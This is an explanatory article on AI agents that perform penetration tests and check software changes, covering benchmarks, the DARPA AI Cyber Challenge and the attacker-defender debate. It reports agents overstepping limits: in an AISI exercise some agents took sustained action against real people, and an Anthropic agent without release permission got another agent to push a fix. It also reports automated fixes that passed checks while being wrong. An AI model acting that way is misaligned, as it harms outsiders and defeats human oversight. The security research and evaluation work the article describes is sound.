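# AI penetration testing in software pipelines and the contest between attackers and defenders

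## Penetration testing, software pipelines and the dispute over who gains

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Until a few years ago, skilled people did this work largely by hand. Since 2023, researchers and companies have built programs that use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do much of it. A software team can run such a program every time its code changes, but attackers can run one too, and security researchers disagree about which side benefits more.

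A tester looks for vulnerabilities (flaws, for short), which are mistakes in software or its settings that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working way of using a flaw to do something the owner did not permit. Both attackers and testers write exploits, and testers do so to prove that a flaw is real.

### What a penetration test involves

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares a penetration test to a visit to the doctor, who looks for high blood pressure before it does any harm. Testers often launch real attacks on systems in daily use, with the tools that criminals use, and they sometimes break things, so a test is riskier than the comparison suggests. They differ from criminals in having permission, so the work starts with a written agreement. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published by the US National Institute of Standards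 and Technology (NIST) in 2008, divides a test into four phases. In the planning phase, the parties agree on the rules and goals and obtain management's approval, and nobody touches the target.

The next phase, discovery, begins with reconnaissance. The testers gather machine names, employee names and software versions from public sources and network scans, then compare them with databases of known flaws and with their own experience. In the attack phase, they try to exploit the flaws they suspect. A successful exploit often gives them only a foothold, such as an ordinary user's account, so they return to discovery to look for a way to gain more rights on the same machine (privilege escalation) or reach the next one (lateral movement). *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts privilege escalation and lateral movement as separate phases. The test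 ends with a report that lists the flaws, rates the risk and recommends repairs.

A vulnerability scanner does much less than a penetration test, because it only looks for signs of known flaws. Scanners produce many false positives, or reports of flaws that aren't real, so somebody has to triage the reports by checking each one, judging how serious it is and deciding what to do about it. Scanners also tend to treat flaws one at a time, whereas most penetration tests, according to NIST, look for combinations that give more access than any single flaw would. The British government's guidance, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, gives an example that involves no broken code, in which a caller gets a contact centre to change the email address on someone else's account, then uses the website's forgotten-password function to take over the account.

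Penetration testing takes expert time and can crash a live system, so NIST judged that one test a year "may be sufficient", with cheaper scans in between. The PCI SSC, which sets security standards for firms handling payment cards, asks for a penetration test at least annually and after any significant change. It also requires automated scans every three months. Hiring more testers was never an easy solution. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) cites an industry estimate that the workforce is short of 4.7 million cybersecurity experts of all kinds.

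Meanwhile, software began to change faster. A team that releases every working day puts out about 250 versions between annual tests, and the testers see only one of them. He et al. conclude that manual testing cannot keep up with how fast organisations now deploy software.

### One code change on its way to users

That pace comes from automation. A CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline is a series of automated steps that build, test and release software each time its code changes. Suppose a programmer at an online shop adds a feature that lets customers attach a photo to a review. She writes a few hundred lines of code and adds a library, written by outsiders, that reads image files. In a NIST reference model, her change goes through the develop, build, test, release and deploy phases before the shop operates it, and control gates between the phases can stop it.

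Two checks run while the code is in development. Static scanning reads the code without running it and flags patterns that often indicate a security flaw, such as a customer's text going straight into a database query. A dependency check compares the image library, and any software it relies on, with lists of known flaws. Teams can set these checks to run on each proposed change, when the change joins the main code, or overnight. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, favours automating them in its guidance *Secure development and integration*. A colleague also reads the change.

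The build phase turns the code and the library into an installable package. It also searches for passwords accidentally left in the code and adds a digital signature so that later phases can detect tampering.

The program then runs in a temporary copy of the shop, its first run outside the programmer's machine. Dynamic scanning sends input to the running program, some of it hostile, and examines the response. Fuzzing, a blunter method, feeds the program malformed input, here perhaps millions of damaged image files, and checks for crashes. If the program passes every check, the pipeline packages the new version, installs it on the shop's servers and monitors it there. NIST advises that a person should still authorise the release.

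These checks are easy to repeat, but each misses a good deal. A dependency check finds only published flaws. A fuzzer detects crashes, but not a photo page that shows one customer another customer's private pictures without crashing. The British guidance therefore recommends automated tests for basic flaws and exploratory testing for those a more advanced attacker would use. Exploratory testing needed people, so the penetration test stayed outside the pipeline and was scheduled separately.

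### What a language-model agent adds

An agent is a language model that runs tools, reads their output and chooses its next step with little human input. Early systems were not agents in this sense. PentestGPT, a research prototype from 2023, could reason about an attack plan, but a person had to type the commands and paste back the results. Developers then gave the models access to tools, feedback from the target and a memory that lasts through the whole test, according to He and colleagues.

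*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic used its own model in a loop to search for unknown flaws in software. The model works as an agent in a sealed-off environment that holds a program and its source code. It reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess and reads the output. If the guess is wrong, the agent uses what it learned to revise the guess and tries again. It finishes by either reporting a flaw, with a demonstration, or reporting that it found none. A second agent then checks whether any reported flaw is real and worth attention.

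An agent testing the shop's photo feature might notice that the code checks who is uploading a picture but never checks who is asking to see one. It would then try to open the picture from a second test account. A fuzzer would have missed this flaw because nothing crashes. Like a human tester, the agent can also keep a small finding and look for another to combine with it; Carlini and colleagues report a browser exploit that combined four flaws.

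Happe and Cito think language models suit penetration testing because so much of it is pattern-matching. They note that over 90% of the world's thousand largest companies use the same Microsoft product to manage accounts and permissions, and that testers apply what they learned at one client to the next. But the models are less reliable. In one case they recount, a researcher ran OpenAI's o3 model a hundred times on part of Linux, the open-source operating system, and eight of the runs found a previously unknown flaw. o3 is old by now, but researchers still launch many runs and keep the good ones. Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs on another operating system, OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total.

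### The life of a flaw

Finding a flaw does not fix it. In the spring of 2026, the steps after discovery took place in public for a Linux flaw nicknamed Copy Fail, which let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The dates below come from UCLA (2026), which urged its readers to patch, and the account of the discovery comes from a news report in Infosecurity Magazine.

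| Step | What happens | Copy Fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduced | A programmer writes the mistake into the code | 2017 |
| Found | Somebody notices it | By March 2026: Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori, using an AI code-analysis tool |
| Reported | The finder tells the maintainers, the people responsible for the software | 23 March 2026 |
| Fixed | The maintainers correct the code | 1 April |
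| Released | Users can obtain a version with the fix | Different dates for different suppliers |
| Installed | Each owner puts that version on each machine | Different dates for different owners |

The fix took nine days. Four weeks later, on 29 April, the flaw became public. A working exploit appeared within 24 hours, and by 30 April UCLA was relaying reports of attacks. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, a security company's guide to the flaw, noted that some major distributions (the packaged versions of Linux that people install) had not yet shipped the fix. For a time, many owners were therefore unable to install the fix while attackers already had a working exploit.

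Even the first step can be hard to date. Carlini and colleagues traced one flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every major video service relies on, to a mistake from 2003. It became a vulnerability only in 2010, when a programmer reorganised the code, and then fuzzers and human reviewers missed it for 16 years. (It was not an especially dangerous one.)

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer about a flaw privately and publishes only after allowing time for a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, gives a supplier 90 days to release an update, then waits 30 days after the release before publishing (Happe and Cito, 2025, *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*). If attackers are already using the flaw, the supplier gets seven days instead of 90. The team adopted this timetable in 2021, when finding a serious flaw still took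 rare expertise. Anthropic says the cost, effort and skill required have since fallen dramatically.

A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix is available when attackers learn of it or use it, though Carlini and colleagues use the term more loosely for any previously unknown flaw. Time to exploit is the interval between a fix or public notice and the first known attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. For Copy Fail, it was about a day from the notice but about four weeks from the fix, so a time-to-exploit figure means little without its starting date.

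### Two positions on who gains

Scholars of war use the term "offence-defence balance" for how much each side must invest to win. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes how Garfinkel and Dafoe applied it to computer security in 2019. For a technology such as AI, the term means how much attackers gain compared with defenders.

The case that defenders will gain more rests on three advantages. A company has the source code of its own products and can run an agent over a new version before it ships, when a flaw has not yet harmed anyone. It may also get a new model before the public does, as when Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing. Most importantly, defenders can fix flaws. Once a fix is on every machine, attackers can no longer use the flaw, and the next one should be harder to find. Carlini and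 colleagues cite fuzzers as a precedent. When fuzzers came into wide use, people feared that attackers would find flaws faster, and attackers did, but fuzzing is now an established defensive tool. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos Preview, so its optimism warrants some caution. Defenders of open-source software also lack the source-code advantage, because attackers can read the code too.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues at length for the opposite view, that AI helps attackers more, because they can tolerate more errors than defenders. An attacker needs only one way in, needs nobody's approval and loses little when an attempt fails, so an unreliable agent is good enough. A defender has to close every way in, and because a faulty patch can itself take a service down, each fix must first pass tests and compatibility checks. By the paper's figure, hospital systems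 take an average of 471 days to deploy a patch. Better testing tools do not remove this problem, because attackers can use them too. The two sides may also find different flaws. Agents explore partly at random, so a defender could repair everything its own search found and still leave open a flaw that an attacker's search found. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, also sees installation as the slow step, and expects AI to help defence more by speeding up the testing of updates than by writing them.

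The two camps disagree less about the order of events than they seem to. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the end but allow that attackers could lead at first. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* predicts a short-term gain for attackers and a possible later shift to defenders. Happe, in netidee's *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), is "cautiously positive in the long run" but expects an uncomfortable transition. They leave open how long the transition will last and whether owners will ever install fixes fast enough to end it.

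*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) compared agents attacking and defending the same targets, and found no statistically significant difference between breaking in and defending when a defence counted only if the service stayed available. This is some evidence against the idea that attack is inherently easier. The experiment doesn't test the argument about slow installation, because it deliberately excluded differences in deployment time.

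The cases since then bear on three questions. Do defenders gain a lasting advantage, or do flaws turn up faster than anyone can install the fixes? If software becomes harder to break, do attackers turn to social engineering (deceiving or pressuring people to get access), as the caller to the contact centre did? And how much software assurance, or justified confidence that software is free of serious flaws and behaves as intended, does a passed test now provide? Radack (2008) already warned in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* that testing does not comprehensively evaluate an organisation's security, at a time when the next attacker was unlikely to have a much better tester than the last one.

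## How AI agents perform in penetration tests

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest comparison of AI agents with human testers. Ten security professionals and several agents tested a university's live network, and the researchers scored what they found. The researchers' own agent came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

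### Ten professionals and an agent on one network

The target was the computer science network of a large research university, with about 8,000 hosts (connected machines). Most ran Unix-like systems, and the rest included a few Windows machines and many small devices. Everyone started with a student's access rights. The professionals received $2,000 each and worked for up to ten hours within four days.

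The researchers' agent, ARTEMIS, uses one language model as a supervisor, which starts other agents to investigate promising leads, up to eight at once in this test. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS reports it. One version ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 alone. The other switched between supervisor models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the detailed work. All these models date from 2025. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

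A tester scored D + E + W for exploiting a flaw and D − 0.2E + W for confirming one without exploiting it. D is the difficulty of detecting the flaw, E is the difficulty of exploiting it, and W is a severity weight from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. The table shows some of the 15 ranked testers.

| Place | Tester | Score | Flaws reported | Share valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
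| 1 | Best professional | 111.4 | 13 | 100% |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 95.2 | 11 | 82% |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 90.0 | 8 | 100% |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 53.2 | 11 | 55% |
| 11 | Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 38.6 | 7 | 57% |
| 13 | Lowest-placed professional | 25.4 | 3 | 100% |
| 15 | CyAgent (a research agent), GPT-5 | 19.4 | 5 | 80% |

The formula rewards technical difficulty, whereas an ordinary penetration test prioritizes easy flaws because attackers will probably use them first. Rewarding difficulty did not decide the result, since the mixed version of ARTEMIS would still have come second on severity alone. On difficulty alone, it would have come third.

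The paper's summary compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version, which ran on GPT-5 alone, came seventh and got five of its 11 reports wrong. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional.

Eight of the ten professionals reported no false positives. ARTEMIS reported several. For example, it tried some default passwords, saw the web server's code for a successful request and reported that it had logged in, but the login had failed and the server had sent back the login page. A person looking at a browser would have seen this at once.

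The agent also missed a serious flaw that eight of the professionals found. The flaw let an intruder take control of a Windows machine through a web page designed for mouse and keyboard. ARTEMIS works by typing commands, and it struggled with the page. It reported some lesser faults in the same product and moved on. Working through typed commands helped ARTEMIS with an old server-management page, whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open it. The professionals gave up, but ARTEMIS got in because it did not need a browser.

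Lin and colleagues then chose four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed and gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying strength. With these hints, it found each flaw at least once. They concluded that the agent could carry out the attacks but had trouble noticing where to try them.

The human professionals also missed many flaws. Together they found 49 different ones, most of them reported by only one or two testers, so no tester came close to a complete list. There were too few testers to check whether the differences in rank were statistically significant. The researchers also note that most penetration tests last a week or two, which gives a patient person more time to build on a first foothold.

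### Errors that carry over between stages

Mistakes like the failed login recur across the research. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review in which five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined 111 studies from 2025 and 2026. They divided an attack into seven stages: reconnaissance, asset discovery, vulnerability discovery, exploit intelligence (working out which exploit fits), privilege escalation, lateral movement and persistence (keeping access once it is gained).

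Agents often manage a single stage but lose track of credentials (passwords and keys), sessions (logged-in connections) and routes (network paths to a given machine) between stages. An agent might find a database password on a web server, record it under the wrong machine, later try it in the wrong place, and drop a line of attack that would have worked. The reviewers trace most failures of lateral movement to an out-of-date picture of the network. Agents also accept plausible output as proof that an action worked, and pass the error on to other agents.

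Modest error rates become serious because a complete attack needs every stage to succeed. If an agent gets through each of seven independent stages 85% of the time, its chance of completing all seven is 0.85⁷, or about 32%. To complete all seven 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 98.5% at every stage. Real stages are not independent. One misfiled password can spoil several later stages, which lowers the chance of finishing, but an agent that notices a failure and tries another way can finish more often than calculated.

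Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, studied how failures change as attacks get longer. They read the records of 200 failed attempts by five systems, from an experiment that used models ranging from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and others of its generation. In 42% of the failures, the agent had a sound idea but lacked the right tool or knowledge. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but forgot earlier discoveries, committed too soon to one path, kept exploring without ever attacking, or failed to connect the steps.

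In the simplest set of tasks, most attacks took one to three steps, and better tools resolved 68% of the failures. On a simulated company network, where an attack took five to ten steps, 79% of the failures remained regardless of the tools used. Deng and colleagues attributed these failures to the agents' inability to judge how hard a path would be before spending effort on it. They expected the problem to persist as models improved.

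### Why results range from 31% to 37 out of 40

Two results in the San Bernardino review look hard to reconcile. AI systems completed 31% of attacks in one set of tests, while a single system succeeded on 37 of 40 networks in another.

The lower figure comes from *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built 12 vulnerable web applications from reports of real incidents. The attacker sees each application only from outside, without its source code. Human experts first broke into the applications and recorded their choices at each stage, which the researchers turned into 346 tasks with known answers. They then tested nine models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7. The models were weak at choosing which flaw to attack next, averaging 0.25 out of 1 for agreement with the experts. Ranking the flaws by a standard severity score did about as well (0.245). Only 26% of the exploits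 the models wrote worked.

In the tests of complete attacks, every AI system used GPT-4o. PentestGPT, the 2023 prototype, succeeded 31% of the time in an automated version and 39% when human experts carried out its suggestions. Two systems designed to work alone succeeded 3% and 6% of the time. Multiplying GPT-4o's scores for the four stages up to a working exploit would predict only about 2%, so this simple calculation can also underestimate success. The stage scores measure how closely a model matches the experts' full lists and priorities, but an attacker needs only one path that works and can retry after a failure.

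In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) simulated 40 company networks of 22 to 50 hosts. One was based on the 2017 break-in at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, where the attackers went from a web server to 48 databases. They counted an attack as a success if it reached at least one important machine or file. The best existing system, which let Claude Sonnet 4 write its own commands, succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks. In runs of that system with several models, between 47% and 90% of the commands had nothing to do with the attack, depending on the model and network. Even relevant tasks often failed because the commands were wrong.

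In Incalmo, the model chooses among five broad tasks instead of writing detailed commands. It can scan a network, move to another machine, gain more rights, search a machine for information, or copy data out. Conventional programs, written in advance by experts, carry out each task with a library of exploits for known flaws. A database outside the model records which machines, flaws and passwords the system has found, and another program works out the possible routes. Agents in the review tended to lose track of these things. With the same model, Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each in model fees.

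The gap between PentestEval's 31% and Incalmo's 37 out of 40 has several causes. In PentestEval, an older model had to choose a flaw in a web application and write a working exploit for it. Incalmo used a newer model, had exploits ready and needed to reach only one valuable target. The gap between 37 and 3 must come from the harness, the software around a model that supplies tools, instructions and memory, because both systems ran the same model on the same networks. Incalmo also succeeded on most of the networks with Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model.

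The same people designed Incalmo and the 40 networks, so the networks may have suited it. Lin and colleagues ran Incalmo with GPT-5 on the university's network, where it stalled during reconnaissance and found nothing. They attribute the failure to its rigid plan of tasks.

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several research systems and three ordinary coding agents on 120 targets, each a single vulnerable application. The best coding agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, running Sonnet 4.5 and unmodified except for a description of the task. It went further than every earlier research system in the comparison. When the researchers replaced either Claude Code or Sonnet 4.5 with an alternative, the combination never confirmed an exploitable flaw.

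Claude Code would download an exploit, abandon it without trying it and start on something unrelated. The researchers built CHECKMATE to move long-range planning from the language model to an older kind of planning program, which keeps a list of actions, the conditions each one requires and the changes it should bring about. The planner works out which actions are possible, the model picks one and carries it out, and the results go back into the planner as new facts.

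CHECKMATE gained user-level command-line access to 88% of the targets and raised the success rate by over 20% compared with unmodified Claude Code. On 20 targets that both could break into, it took under eight minutes and cost 68 cents on average, less than half of Claude Code's time and cost. It was also more consistent, which matters for a team that repeats the same test each week. On about a quarter of the tasks, Claude Code succeeded at least once but not in all three attempts. Because each target was a single application, the experiment provides little evidence about lateral movement.

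Newer models reduce the importance of the harness in some settings. Deng and colleagues compared five systems on 104 web tasks. The systems completed 27% to 39% of the tasks with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with GPT-5, so the worst system with the newer model beat the best with the older one. But a harness can make up for a weaker model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that the consulting firm had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished unaided. Adding a cheap harness then closed the gap. A ranking of models without a harness is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker with a weaker model and some engineering skill can do.

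### Current models on simulated networks

Advances in models since the spring of 2026 have made much of this evidence outdated. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

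AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. Most test targets have a planted flaw, so an agent can assume that a solution exists. Critics have long objected that attackers can't assume this about real systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never took over the network.

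GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version, so ordinary customers should not expect the same performance. The NCSC still urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments in response to the result, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

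This result counts against the expectation that long attacks would defeat agents however good the models became. It also makes the San Bernardino review out of date, although the review reached the press a day after AISI published. The review covers recent studies, but recent studies can use old models, as PentestEval does with GPT-4o. Those older systems did have the planning problems the review describes, but such problems no longer stop the strongest models from taking over a simulated company network.

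Weaker models still struggle with The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. NIST tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. GLM-5.2, which in June 2026 was the best at hacking among models that anyone can download, reached step 11.

Even strong models still struggle to find difficult flaws in real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a test in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". In another set of tests, models had to carry out complete attacks and recover from failures along the way. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was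 59%, up from 27%. That is a large gain in one generation, but a defender could not yet rely on a single run to find every flaw.

### Defenders, noise and damage

None of these successes came against a security team trying to stop the attack. Nobody was monitoring Zero Energy or The Last Ones. Singer and colleagues left detection and blocking out of Incalmo's design. Even on the university's live network, the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked.

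Test networks are also unusually small and uncluttered. Incalmo's largest had 50 hosts, while the university's network had 8,000, and an agent there had to pick out a few promising machines among forgotten devices and dead ends. An agent's scans and failed logins also leave traces that monitoring software can detect. If half of an agent's commands are irrelevant, a laboratory loses a little time and money, but on a monitored network any one of those commands might raise an alarm and end the attack.

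The lack of defenders in evaluations matters more for judging attackers than for judging testers. A tester with the owner's permission doesn't need to hide, so an agent that is easily detected can still do useful work for a defender. An intruder using the same agent could lose access before reaching anything valuable. This risk partly offsets the attacker's greater tolerance for error, but nobody can say by how much until more evaluations include a working defence.

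Penetration tests on live systems can cause damage, whereas a simulated network can be rebuilt. Lin and colleagues warn that a large scan can slow or stop a service, and that some ways of testing a database can alter or delete its contents. Agents may also act outside the system they are meant to test. During an AISI exercise that covered seven models and 122 runs, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people in a small number of runs. AISI published an incident report in August 2026 and paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most of its testing around the end of September, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering its test design.

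Researchers have paid less attention to controlling agents than to making them effective. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that the field had built agents that can act, but had not yet set firm limits on their authority or made their behaviour auditable. The San Bernardino reviewers want agents to undo every change they make during a test.

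On the university network, no agent went outside the agreed target. A member of the research team watched every agent session and could stop it at any moment, while a member of the IT department monitored the network. The $18 and $59 hourly rates cover only the fees for using the models, not the cost of this supervision.

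## AI security testing of every code change

An agent that attacks a whole network takes hours and needs supervision, so it suits occasional tests better than a pipeline that receives a new change every few minutes. Checking a single change is a smaller job because the agent has the source code and most of the program is unchanged. OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents for this work. Google has Big Sleep, which searches for flaws, and CodeMender, which repairs them. XBOW sells an agent that attacks running web applications, much as an outside tester would.

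### From a change to a proposed fix

OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, from October 2025, describes steps that Anthropic's products follow in much the same order. Aardvark was an agent running on GPT-5. OpenAI has since renamed it Codex Security and made it part of Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders.

The agent begins with the repository, which holds a project's code and the history of its changes. It reads the code and writes a threat model, a short summary of what the program has to protect and where an attack could come from. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* recommends listing the places where outside input enters, the points where the program trusts a user, and the sensitive data. For the online shop with the new photo feature, these would include the upload form, the login and the customers' private pictures. People can edit the threat model, and sometimes have to, because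 the code doesn't show how a company has set up its servers or which risks it has decided to accept, as Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* acknowledges.

When the programmer submits her change, the agent compares it with the threat model and the rest of the code, and looks for a way to misuse it. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* argues that the hardest flaws are usually ones that static scanners don't look for, in which the code appears to make a security check but the check doesn't guarantee what the rest of the system relies on. The missing check on the shop's photo page is roughly this kind of flaw. Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* advises customers to keep their older scanners anyway, because those apply the same rules every time.

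The agent then has to show that the suspected flaw is real. Codex Security tries to trigger it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a successful attack does no harm. Anthropic's scanning plug-in has other agents examine each finding before it goes into the report. A working attack is stronger evidence than a review because anyone can rerun it. An agent that only reviews another agent's reasoning may repeat its mistakes, especially if both run on the same model.

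The tools then draft a fix. According to OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*, Codex Security adds, where possible, a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Anthropic's plug-in passes the fix to a separate agent, which runs the project's own tests. It withholds the fix unless it can confirm that the fix removes the flaw, adds no new one and leaves the program's behaviour otherwise unchanged.

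With both companies' products, a person makes the final decision to change a customer's code. Anthropic gives agents more freedom with its own code. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that several agents, each with a narrow task, review every pull request (a proposal to merge a change into the main code). People review regulated or critical code and check a sample of the automatic approvals.

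Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, also recounts a failure by an agent that investigates faults in the live service but had no permission to release fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another agent, which could write code, to push a fix. A human review caught this. Clinton's lesson was to limit what an agent can reach, including other agents, rather than rely on its instructions.

OpenAI's figures on how well its product works come from its own tests and customers. Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test repositories. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, from March 2026, reports 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings in 1.2 million commits (saved changes), together about one per hundred commits. It also reports that false positives fell by more than half during the trial, but gives no absolute rate, so a buyer can't tell how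 many of the findings were real.

### The DARPA final of August 2025

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, was a more controlled test. Seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours finding and fixing flaws without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the two-year competition. The systems used models that are now well over a year old, so the scores are out of date, but the ways the automatic fixes went wrong are still relevant.

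The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on past mistakes, in real open-source projects, including the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), several of whom belonged to the winning team, analysed the results in *SoK*. They describe four tasks that copied events in a real pipeline. The systems searched the whole program when the developers released a version, and searched each change when somebody merged it. They also judged whether a static scanner's alerts were real, and combined all the evidence about one flaw into a single report.

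A fix earned three to six points, a proof that a flaw existed earned one or two, and a verdict on an alert earned at most one. A linked report could earn or lose seven points, because a wrong one wastes the most developer time. Late answers earned less. The organisers also reduced a system's score on each challenge according to its share of correct submissions, r. A system that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%, which fits a penalty of (1 − r)⁴. At 90% accuracy the penalty is 0.01%, so a few mistakes barely affected a score, but frequent wrong guesses lowered it noticeably. Theori, the firm whose researcher later found Copy Fail, scored more than the runner-up before this penalty and came third after it.

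DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so older reports give 77% and 61% for the final. All these percentages are combined results, so a company running only one of the systems should expect lower rates.

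DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, not per fixed flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts each proof, fix, verdict or linked report as a success and gives total spending as $359,000, which works out to about 2,360 successes at $152 each. Seven perfect systems could not have achieved that many on the planted flaws and alerts, so the count probably includes duplicates. One broken system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Dividing total spending by the 43 planted flaws that the systems fixed gives about $8,300 per flaw. That figure is too high as a guide for one company, because seven teams were paying to search for the same flaws.

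The results support testing each change. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same programs, and it could detect 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The competing systems found another 22, and 15 of those were in tasks that showed the system a recent change. Pointing the language models to the changed code helped them reason about what input would trigger the flaw.

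Fixing bugs was less reliable than finding them. Even in the two highest-scoring systems, 16% and 21% of the fixes were wrong. When Zhang and colleagues gave the proofs to Claude Code, working alone with a 2025 model, experts found that 38% of the fixes that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some of these wrong fixes limited the number of repetitions instead of correcting an endless loop. One stopped an image library from crashing but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another introduced a memory leak. The fixes passed because no test covered the behaviour they broke.

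Some automatic judgements in a more recent report may be mistaken in the same way. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that by June, Codex Security had scanned over 30 million commits in more than 30,000 codebases. People had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, while software had judged over 500,000 to be fixed. OpenAI also says that the bottleneck is now fixing flaws rather than finding them, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing found too.

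Much of the competition depended on engineering. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for Trail of Bits, largely because its system kept running. Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once built, which probably stalled the systems that came second and third. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system using only ordinary fuzzing and a simple repair agent would have reached the top three if it had worked reliably.

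The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste reports that engineers eventually reproduced 27 candidates, though not all were security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, tell users to expect errors of any type when it processes a file, so they do not treat an error as a vulnerability. Woeste suggests having such systems check a project's documentation before they report anything.

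All seven teams published their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote in *OSS-CRS* in March that all seven systems remained largely unusable outside their original teams. In August, Chin and colleagues revised this to "the majority". The systems depended on cloud infrastructure that had disappeared with the competition. OSS-CRS is a framework meant to make them usable again, and Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* in April that the Open Source Security Foundation had adopted it.

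Some of the teams have since found flaws outside the competition. Woeste reports that FuzzingBrain, the system that came fourth, has found 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and fixed 36. Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, and nine of those flaws have a fix.

### Thirteen alarms a day

Suppose the online shop's programmers make 200 changes a day, and 2% of the changes contain a real flaw. An agent checks each change, detects 80% of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the clean changes. Four changes have a flaw and 196 don't, so the agent raises 4 × 0.80 = 3.2 true alarms and 196 × 0.05 = 9.8 false ones. About a quarter of the 13 alarms are real. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, checking them all takes six and a half hours a day, about five of them spent on false alarms.

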